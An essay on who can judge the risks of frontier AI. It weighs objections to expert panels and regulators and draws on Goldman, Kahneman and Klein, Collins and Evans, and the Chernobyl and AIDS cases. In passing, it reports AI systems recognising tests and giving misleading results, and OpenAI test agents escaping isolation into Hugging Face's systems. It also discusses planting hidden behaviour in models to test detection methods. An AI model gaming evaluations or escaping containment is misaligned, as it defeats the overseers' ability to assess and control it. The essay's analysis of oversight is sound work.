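# Technical experts or committees: who can judge the risks of AI, and who counts as an expert

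## What do the objections say, and what are they aimed at?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. The dangers that people attribute to these models range from fraud and cyberattacks to the escape of AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. Governments, the United Nations and the companies themselves have set up or proposed bodies to examine those dangers and sometimes to act on them. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a group of 40 experts describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they decide, but the moment to decide may have passed by the time they have it.

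Critics of these bodies tend to conflate three claims, any one of which could be true even if the others are false. The skill objection is that only people with technical skill can judge the risks of AI. The panel objection is that no panel, however skilled, can settle disputed risks in a field that changes within months. The delay objection is that oversight by officials and committees slows progress.

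### Three separate claims

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the skill objection in September 2026 at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. His reasoning was that AI is complicated but still a computer system (Infobae, *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones*, 2026). "We don't need any new laws," he told the audience (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026).

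Besides his claim about engineers' skill, Huang holds that market forces already push companies to hold back products they do not trust. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that he advises businesses to move as fast as possible but pause at any sign that they are losing control. But even if engineers have all the knowledge he credits them with, the market might not make their employers use it. Infobae cites as a counterexample the 2024 failure at the security firm CrowdStrike, which grounded thousands of flights.

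Elon Musk proposes a variant in which the leading AI companies would review one another's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). That would also be a committee, made up of engineers. So the skill objection is in itself about who should sit on committees rather than whether to have them.

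*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, makes the objection to panels. It argues that international institutions that seek consensus are "ill-suited to keep up with rapidly-changing technologies". This criticism can include two complaints. One is about speed, since the models will have changed by the time the members agree. The other is about authority, and would apply even if a panel could report overnight, because no appointed group has the standing to make the losing side accept its verdict when researchers disagree in good faith. AEI emphasizes the complaint about speed.

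Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made the delay objection in New Delhi in February 2026, in a speech rejecting global governance of AI. He said a policy focus on safety and speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries, Mint reported. In the newsletter article *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, prof serious (2026), a chartered engineer, makes the milder argument that rules based on speculative harms obstruct the experiments that would show what the risks are. Instead of premature rules, prof serious calls for more skilled oversight, through public investment in the technical capacity to watch closely and intervene quickly.

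People who make the skill objection trust experts to get the answer right, while those who make the panel objection doubt that a group of experts has the authority or time to give one. Someone can hold both views, but then has to explain what engineers lose when they join a panel.

One possible explanation for the difference between panels and company engineers is that panels distort judgement. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute argues in an older statement, *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, that official statements from international bodies encourage groupthink and marginalise sceptics. This would explain the difference only if company engineers were free of pressure to conform, which I doubt, since their employers have launch dates to meet. A better explanation is that engineers know their own system because they can test it, whereas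 a panel has to judge a whole field. I think this is right, but it narrows the skill objection considerably, because it only shows that engineers are better judges of their own systems.

Builders' knowledge of their own system does not extend to what strangers will do with it. Builders also disagree with each other. Earlier in the same Dreamforce keynote, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued for slowing AI down, and anyone following the advice to "leave it to the people who build it" would have no way to choose between his view and Huang's.

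Some critics avoid the tension by dropping the skill objection. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks a public letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development. The piece objects to giving a committee discretionary power over the rate of progress, and adds that being the best at training an AI system "confers no expertise in statecraft". This position is consistent, but it doesn't support leaving safety to the people who build AI.

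### The bodies and their powers

Much criticism of oversight misfires because the critic attacks a body for a power it does not have.

A consensus panel is a group of appointed experts who report what a field agrees and disagrees on. The UN's scientific panel on AI is one. According to the UN's *FAQ*, it has no role in setting rules, enforcing standards or prescribing policy.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules, demand information or restrict a product. The European Commission has that role for general-purpose models in the European Union under the AI Act. *Article 91*, in the Commission's guide to the Act, covers requests for documents and information. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, it can request measures against a risk if an evaluation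 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The power to request access is relevant to the skill objection because a company's engineers look more skilled partly because they have more access. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to specialised chips and to the models' output can do the research that would hold the companies to account. A government can fix a lack of access with laws and money more quickly than it can fix a lack of skill.

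Governments still intervene where no regulator exists. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Critics who compare having a regulator with having no government interference are therefore using the wrong baseline, at least for the United States.

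A standards body writes technical rules, such as how to test an AI model. Companies choose whether to adopt them unless a law or contract binds them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stronger body for AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees securities brokers in the United States. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that AI companies would have too much influence over how such a body operates and who pays for it.

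Government testing centres examine models and tell officials what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their public release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's original name, states that its purpose is to learn what new models can do and so inform later regulation. The institute is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained, and it does not intend its results to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

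Last, a company safety board is a committee, inside a company or attached to it, that reviews models before release. The company decides what powers the board has, from advice to a veto, and can often withdraw them.

The objection about delay applies most strongly to a regulator or a board with a veto, since either can hold a product back. A panel that publishes reports cannot directly delay anything. Kratsios nevertheless singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum with no regulatory or enforcement role, for spreading "a general atmosphere of fear". His defenders could reply that fearful reports later become rules. That may be true, but they would need evidence that the reports have this influence. AEI complains that the UN cannot enforce anything. A critic who makes both complaints has to explain how the UN could hold back an industry if it is too weak to matter.

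### Assessment and adjudication

Assessment means summarising the evidence and its uncertainty, whereas adjudication means ruling on which side of a dispute is right. Suppose half the researchers in a field expect a safeguard to fail against determined attackers and half expect it to hold. An assessor would report the split, the experiments supporting each side and what further test might narrow the disagreement, while an adjudicator would decide which half is right.

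Consensus panels mostly produce assessments. The UN panel's report, for example, records a broad consensus, but no member is expected to endorse every point. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take on this sort of work. It defends the same idea of consensus, which aims to bring debate and uncertainty into the open and doesn't require researchers to agree on everything.

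This answers much of the complaint about authority, because people can learn where the disagreement lies from a panel without accepting the panel as a judge. The complaint about speed still applies, because a summary can go out of date as easily as a verdict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) acknowledges this problem, noting that the UN panel is expected to produce timely, adaptive reports, unlike most scientific panels, whose subjects change slowly.

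The two activities are harder to separate in practice than in definition. Someone has to choose which studies to include and decide when a minority view is too weak to mention, and each choice is a small ruling. CEI's worry about marginalised sceptics properly applies to these choices, and it is a reason to publish dissenting views and the grounds for leaving out a study or view.

Regulators face a different problem because they must act while the dispute is open. They can withdraw a model without deciding which researchers are right, since "serious and substantiated concern" is a threshold for action that can be met before the science is settled. Taken as a point about settling disputes, the panel objection does not show that nobody may act while a dispute is unsettled.

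### One decision, taken apart

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and wants to sell access to it. Deciding whether the model should be released involves at least five questions, which call for more than one kind of expert.

| Part of the question | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Measurement |
| How likely is harm? | Forecast |
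| How well do the safeguards work? | Measurement in tests, forecast in use |
| What would the harm cost? | Forecast of the damage, value judgement about its weight |
| Who may impose the risk, and on whom? | Value judgement |

Evaluators are people or organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An evaluator can, for example, give a model 100 programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. The count is imperfect, because the UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. But it is still a measurement, and evaluators need skill and access to the model to make it well.

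Testing the model cannot establish how likely harm is, because that depends on who buys access, what they want and how fast other people repair their software. Safeguards can be partly tested. The company can count how many forbidden requests its filters stop, but it has to guess how well they will work against attackers who have not yet tried. In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI, which were meant to run in isolation with no internet access, broke out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

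Some invented figures show how much each part matters. Suppose that without safeguards there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack in the first year that costs $10 billion. In tests the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, which cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to $10 million. If the model brings its users $30 million of benefit that year, releasing it produces a net gain of $20 million. But if the safeguards stop only half of the attacks in real use, the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 million, and release produces a net loss of $20 million, even though the model's measured ability is the same.

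Two engineers could also agree on every figure in the favourable case and still disagree about release. The company and its customers would benefit, but the harm may fall on patients in a hospital whose computers fail, who never agreed to the risk. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answers that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. No test of a model could show that he is entitled to make it. Ramos also separates assessing a risk from deciding how much of it a society should accept, and would leave neither to the companies alone.

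The skill objection is strong on ability and on tested safeguards, but weak on who may impose a risk. The panel objection is strongest against the forecasts, where no one can rerun the test. The delay objection is compatible with all five answers. It concerns the cost of asking, which can be added to the same calculation. If the safeguards are sound, a one-month review forgoes a twelfth of the $20 million gain, or about $1.7 million. If they are weak and the reviewers find out and stop the release, the review saves $20 million. On these figures, a review that always catches weak safeguards is worth its cost when the chance that they are weak is above 1 in 13. If reviewers miss half of the weak safeguards, that threshold rises to about 2 in 15, so whether the delay is worth its cost depends partly on the reviewers' skill.

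## How can an outsider judge between experts who disagree?

If the value of a review depends on the reviewers' skill, officials have to pick skilled reviewers, but they usually cannot check that skill themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the general problem of a novice who hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. She doesn't trust any opinion of her own enough to judge theirs by it, and she has to decide before she could learn the subject. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one of them more than the other.

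He defines expertise by truth rather than reputation. An expert in the strong sense has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can reach true answers to new questions in it. An expert in the weak sense knows the state of the evidence and who holds which view, even if her own answers are mostly wrong. She doesn't need contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. If two researchers contradict each other on most of a field's main questions, at most one of them is an expert in the strong sense, though both may be experts in the weak sense. A panel that only assesses evidence can manage with experts in the weak sense, but one that decides which side is right has to find experts in the strong sense.

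Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to judge between two experts: the arguments they exchange, whether other experts agree with them, third parties' appraisals of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments and credentials

Most of what experts say in a technical argument is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check the premises or how strongly they support the conclusion. But she can watch how the experts answer objections. If one engineer answers every objection to a safeguard and the other has no reply to a reported way around it, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because coaching can produce those too. Even the better sign can mislead, since a true answer may take much longer to explain than a false one.

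Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A degree shows that established members of a field judged the candidate competent in the methods and facts they consider basic, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where credentials are common but the evidence for real expertise is weak. Credentials can also certify the wrong skill. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and study models, but it gives an official little evidence that they can forecast what criminals will do with those models.

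### What agreement is worth

Counting heads seems the obvious way to settle a dispute between two experts, and a little probability theory shows when it works. The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes's rule for updating them is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

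Suppose a novice gives even odds to the claim that a safeguard will fail within a year. An expert predicts failure 75% of the time when the safeguard is going to fail and 25% of the time when it is going to hold. Her prediction of failure has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it moves the novice's odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If three such experts independently predict failure, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. If the second and third merely repeat the first, they would have said the same thing whether or not she was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

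Goldman states the condition generally. For a claim H and experts X and Y, Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Expert Y's agreement with expert X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower fails this condition, and so does someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time if her agreement has no connection with whether X is right. Y can meet the condition by running a separate experiment, or by checking X's reasoning carefully enough that she would probably have caught a mistake.

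Real experts mostly fall between independence and copying. Suppose the second and third experts each have a 50% chance of deferring to the first and otherwise judge for themselves. Once the first has predicted failure, each of the others will agree with probability 0.875 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) if the safeguard will fail, and 0.625 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) if it will hold. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4. If all three predict failure, the odds are 3 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 5.9 to 1, which is a probability of 85%.

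Shared data are worse, because they limit what any number of experts can show. Suppose that all the experts rely on one set of test results, which has a three in four chance of being right, and that each expert misreads it one time in ten. One expert's opinion then gives odds of 7 to 3 that the conclusion is right. Three who agree give odds of almost exactly 3 to 1, and even a thousand could not raise the odds above that. Their agreement shows only that they have read the results correctly, and the results themselves may be wrong. Shared training causes the same problem when everyone learned one method with one blind spot, and shared funding causes it when a single funder decides which questions people study.

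A minority of experts can outweigh a majority whose members don't judge independently. Suppose the odds on a claim start even, and each independent opinion multiplies them by 3 if it supports the claim or by 1/3 if it opposes it. If five experts echo one leader in support and two others disagree independently, the odds on the majority's claim are 3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 to 3. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

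The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts formed their views may presume they did so independently until she has evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third parties, and that novices know this. His reply looks right for AI, since a few companies control access to the most capable models and many researchers have to work from what those companies publish.

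In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, because followers choose their leaders. If capable people could have followed anyone and most of them picked X, their choice is evidence about X even if they now repeat whatever X says. The number of followers is then some evidence, but only if they could judge X's competence when they chose.

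An expert's interests also affect the likelihood ratio. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion and no good drug received one, then 90% of the bad drugs in company-sponsored studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 24% in nonprofit-sponsored studies. Avoiding one would therefore multiply the odds that a drug is good by only about 1.1 in a company-sponsored study, against about 4 in a nonprofit-sponsored one. But companies may pay for trials mainly of drugs they expect to succeed, in which case a smaller share of their drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion and bias explains less of the gap.

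Employees of AI developers have an interest in a verdict that lets a product launch. Researchers whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous have an interest in the opposite verdict, and Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to win money. Novices find this kind of bias hardest to detect because the other experts they would consult share it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices have little hope of settling the technical question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better-justified view. Unlike a private citizen, an official deciding whether a model can be released cannot respond by suspending judgement, because doing nothing also has consequences. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 is therefore useful to her.

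### Track records and feedback

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check statements that only experts can assess today. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has a source of knowledge that others lack, and the novice can infer this without learning any astronomy. She can also place some trust in people trained by a proven expert. But she can seldom get the records. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness was right before.

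The field must also allow people to build a good record. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools. Kahneman's studied the errors that experts make, and Klein's studied how firefighters and nurses decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that recognisable signs come before particular outcomes, and the professional must have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who cares for newborn babies meets both conditions, because infections have early signs and she soon learns which babies were ill. A stock-picker fails the first, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise.

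An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because people cannot tell by feel whether an intuition comes from skill. Professionals also tend to be better at some parts of their job than others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and took their illness as proof of his skill.

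Kahneman and Klein's main example of an environment without enough regularity comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of long-range forecasts. Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts on political and economic events forecast no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. If they are right, appointing cleverer forecasters would not help much. Their explanation covers only distant events, and they allow that such experts may be skilled at short-term judgements, where feedback arrives sooner.

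When the available cues predict an outcome only weakly, a formula often does better than a person, mainly because it weighs the cues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But a formula needs many similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and the novel risks of AI meet neither requirement.

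These conditions apply to intuition. A researcher who derives a forecast step by step from an explicit model does not need many earlier cases, but she has to show that the model fits the world, and the novice again faces arguments he cannot check.

Some fields may offer outsiders no way to tell who is competent. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), by the philosopher Nguyen, calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders cannot test competence in it, either directly or through a connected field where they can. Particle physics is not an island. A layperson cannot recognise a good particle physicist, but she can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physics. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands. He suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was close enough to an island to function as one for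 a time.

He rejects the view that expert advice is useless on an island, because people with partial competence can still learn from others. They can notice, for example, that a colleague's arguments keep improving their own views. A complete novice lacks the competence to do this. People who start with bad judgement will pick bad advisers, who then confirm their mistakes, and this can happen even when nobody is lazy or dishonest.

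Nguyen also argues that two sides can settle a dispute by appealing to experts only if they share a way of picking them, which they lack on the subjects he calls cognitive islands. Even if libertarians and progressives agree on who counts as an economist, they will rank the economists differently. If a government appoints a panel on such a subject, the two sides will argue about who should be on it instead.

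### When nobody knows the right result

Experts at the frontier of a science may also disagree about the tests, so independent testing may not settle their dispute. The sociologist of science Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Researchers normally check that an instrument works by seeing whether it gives the right result. When they are looking for something new, they need a working instrument to find out what the right result is, so they cannot check the instrument this way. Someone whose claim fails a repeat test can therefore always answer that the others did the test badly.

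Collins studied the dispute over Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Weber reported about a thousand times as many as physicists expected from general relativity. Six other groups looked and found nothing. No one could tell from these failures alone whether the waves were absent or the six groups had built poor detectors.

Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, argues that the evidence did break the circle. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They ran Weber's preferred analysis method on their own data and still found no waves. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, whereas Weber's method missed such pulses. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors, and he had once reported matches between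 recordings made four hours apart. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim, though he defended it until he died in 2000.

Collins replies that the pulses need not have ended the argument, because Weber could have denied that they resembled gravitational waves. He adds that he never claimed that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. These concessions make the two accounts closer than they first look. Collins is right that no single check forces a determined opponent to give in, but Franklin shows that enough different checks can make the opponent's excuses much less plausible than the alternative, which is enough for an outsider who has to choose. When physicists accepted a detection decades later, Collins (2016) observed in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that they could then judge an experiment's competence by its outcome.

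The physicists took about six years to agree on Weber's claim, even though several groups could build their own instruments and were willing to compare them. Outside evaluators of frontier AI often depend on the developer for access, and the disputed model may be obsolete within months.

### Which AI risks give feedback?

Tests of what a model can do come closest to giving experts the quick, clear feedback that a nurse gets on the ward. When an evaluator sets a model to break into flawed software, anyone can see within hours whether it got in. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave it poor instructions or too little time. Outsiders should therefore put more trust in an expert who demonstrates a dangerous ability than in one who reports looking for it and finding nothing.

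Tests of how a model will behave when unobserved are harder to interpret. The UN panel warned that leading systems increasingly recognise tests, so a clean result could come from a safe model or from one that recognised the test. The typhoid doctor's problem also arises here, since a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may be teaching it to spot the test. Evaluators could borrow the physicists' remedy by training a model to hide a known bad behaviour and checking whether their methods find it. A sceptic could answer, as Collins would predict, that planted behaviour differs from behaviour that arises by itself, but the exercise would still expose methods that miss even planted behaviour.

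Fraud and ordinary cyberattacks happen often enough for people to learn from them, although victims hide losses and investigators cannot always tell whether a criminal used AI. Researchers can also score forecasts of what models will be able to do in a year or two, because they soon see the results.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes get almost no feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. After ten years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio would favour the second expert by only about 1.1 to 1. The ratio would take roughly 110 such years to reach 3, the weight of a single expert's word in the safeguard example. A forecast of 1 in 10 a year is much easier to check, because ten years without a catastrophe would count against it by nearly 3 to 1.

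Near misses supply some of the missing evidence. Anyone who predicted an escape like that of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 deserves some credit for judging containment in tests. That success is much weaker evidence that the same person can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, just as skill at forecasting rain does not carry over to hail. Track records also become less useful over time, because signs that mattered in last year's models may mean little in this year's.

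The questions about AI risk that come closest to Nguyen's islands are how much a harm matters and who may impose it on others. Later events may show how many people suffered, but not whether the benefits to others justified the risk, so nobody can earn a track record in judging such questions that both sides would accept.

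## Does expertise belong only to the people who build the technology?

Goldman's tests help a novice choose between people who already claim to be experts, but they don't settle who the candidates should be. Someone appointing a panel on AI could invite only people who have trained frontier models, or she could also invite security specialists and biologists, or nurses whose hospital uses a chatbot. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves, and his long-time co-author Robert Evans proposed a general way to make this choice.

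### Legitimacy and extension

Collins and Evans argue that officials risk paralysis if they refer technical decisions to the widest democratic process, and public opposition if they rely on expert advice alone. Collins and Evans call the second danger the problem of legitimacy, in which people stop trusting decisions that experts make among themselves, especially in secret. From the 1970s onwards, sociologists responded by arguing for wider participation, because they had found that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that scientists need. But this created what Collins and Evans call the problem of extension, which is how far participation should reach. There is no reason to limit it if nothing separates experts from everyone else.

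Officials can't identify the experts by waiting to see who turns out to be right, because politics moves faster than scientific agreement. Collins and Evans therefore define an expert as someone with long, specialised experience that bears on the question, with or without a certificate. This definition includes some people without degrees but excludes most scientists. Collins and Evans give scientists no more authority than any other citizen on subjects outside their own specialty.

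Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language and reasoning without the ability to do its work. They add "referred expertise" for people such as the manager of a large scientific project, who understands what it takes to contribute to the project's field from having done research in a related science.

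They also split a decision into a technical phase and a political phase. People take part in the technical phase on merit and must do so in person, since nobody can exercise a skill by proxy. Citizens and anyone with a stake in the decision have a right to take part in the political phase, where a vote or survey can gather their views or a lawyer can speak for them.

On this theory the public sometimes gets too large a role. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other specialists noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.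 There were also no rails beyond the point of impact that might have pierced the flask. Viewers had no way to know that these details mattered. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation to specialists, including some chosen by environmental groups. People watching an AI company publicly demonstrate its safeguards are in the same position as those viewers, because only a specialist would notice which attacks the company had left out.

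### The imitation test

Most members of any AI panel cannot build a frontier model, so it matters whether interactional expertise is real. Collins tested it on himself by going to nearly every conference and workshop that gravitational-wave physicists held from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. He could talk physics with them over dinner, but he could not do a calculation or help build a detector.

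*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a fellow physicist in the field. Nine other physicists read the paired answers without names and tried to identify which were Collins's. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

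In 2015, after about a decade of spending less time in the field, he repeated the exercise with eight new questions. One question asked how a laser ten times as powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. This time he had other people answer the questions too, for comparison. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Average score from gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from ordinary social scientists |
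|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins scored close to the specialists. The astronomers and astrophysicists had picked up some of the subject from seminars and committee work, but they did little better than the social scientists, averaging 2.4 points a question, where 2 meant "unconvincing". The ordinary social scientists gave everyone about the same mark, and an official who has to choose experts has the same difficulty telling them apart.

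One man's scores are weak evidence, especially when he invented the concept being tested. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports the same pattern in a set of imitation games, where people well versed in a group's language were indistinguishable from its practitioners, while people less well versed were not. These games test what people can say about a subject, so they don't show that a fluent outsider would notice a faulty instrument in a laboratory.

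The second test also showed that Collins's knowledge was going out of date. He was sure that the physicists were wrong about why a detector might be built underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air, which had been the accepted view ten years earlier. The physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the earth's surface mattered more.

Losing track of whom to take seriously bothered Collins more. He knew roughly 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days after a possible detection in 2015. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. This kind of knowledge can matter more than anything written in a paper. Weber published a paper in 1996 that looked respectable to outsiders, but when Collins asked around the field, he found nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility. Collins thinks a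 short conversation can fill a technical gap, but getting to know a community takes years. AI systems change within months, so someone who left the field two years ago may be as confidently wrong as Collins was about the wind.

### The sheep farmers

In the theory's best-known case, officials overlooked the expertise of shepherds. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of north-west England. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found that lamb from the Cumbrian fells contained 1,500 becquerels of it per kilogram, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June it imposed a three-week ban on moving and slaughtering sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales. This ban and similar controls elsewhere in the country covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the British flock, according to *The co-expertise experience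 of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. The last farms in England and Wales came out of the controls in June 2012, 26 years later, according to the Food Standards Agency.

The early advice was wrong about the soil. According to *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, it rested on measurements from lowland farms, where the soil is rich in clay. Clay binds caesium tightly, so grass takes up little of it. The upland soils have little clay and a lot of organic matter, so caesium kept moving from soil to grass to sheep.

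The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how the farmers responded. In Collins and Evans's retelling, the farmers knew how sheep behave and how rainwater moves on the fells, and both mattered for limiting the contamination. They had also lived beside the Sellafield nuclear site since soon after the Second World War, so they had long practice in judging its operators' claims and trusted them less than a newcomer would. The government's scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

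This story contains two separate mistakes, one about soil and one about managing the flocks, though people often tell it as one of scientists refuted by farmers. The farmers could have helped with the flocks, but nobody could have worked out how caesium binds to clay from knowing sheep and rainwater. Correcting the assumption about soil required another scientist, such as a soil scientist who worked on peat. The Country Landowners' Association, which was on the farmers' side, made the error about soil too. Its report relied on an American study of silt loam, and Hansard (1988) records the government's objection that such soil was nothing like the peat of the British uplands, which was by then a fair point.

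Collins and Evans don't know whether the farmers' advice ever reached the scientists' main discussions, so this is a case of neglected knowledge rather than success. They argue that the farmers needed a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist, to put their points in terms officials would find harder to dismiss. Better still, the scientists could have learned enough to understand the farmers, because two groups can combine what they know if one understands the other's language.

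The farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates, so the case doesn't prove that the public in general has technical expertise. They also stood to lose money, which gave them a separate claim to be heard. To separate the two claims, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' stake, while the farmers would still have had the knowledge.

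Wynne himself argues in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that people's belief in scientific advice depends mainly on their trust in the institutions giving it, and so on the social relationships and identities that they feel are affected. False certainty damaged that trust. In *The science of the lambs*, Collins and Pinch (2014) quote a local representative of the National Farmers' Union who joked that a new age of enlightenment might be near now that a scientist had admitted he didn't know.

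### The AIDS activists

AIDS patients and their supporters in the United States got much further than the shepherds. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they campaigned in the mid-1980s for the Food and Drug Administration to approve experimental drugs sooner. Later they realized that faster approval was of little use when there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the clinical trials run by the National Institutes of Health.

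Leaders of the AIDS activist movement taught themselves the science. They often started with the written plan for one trial, then learned how the drug acted, how the virus multiplied and how regulators made decisions. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

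The activists also understood better than the researchers how patients behaved in trials. Researchers wanted "clean" data from uniform groups of patients, so they excluded people who had taken certain other medicines. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from a viral infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Rules like these led some desperate patients to lie to get into a trial, or to take other medicines secretly once enrolled.

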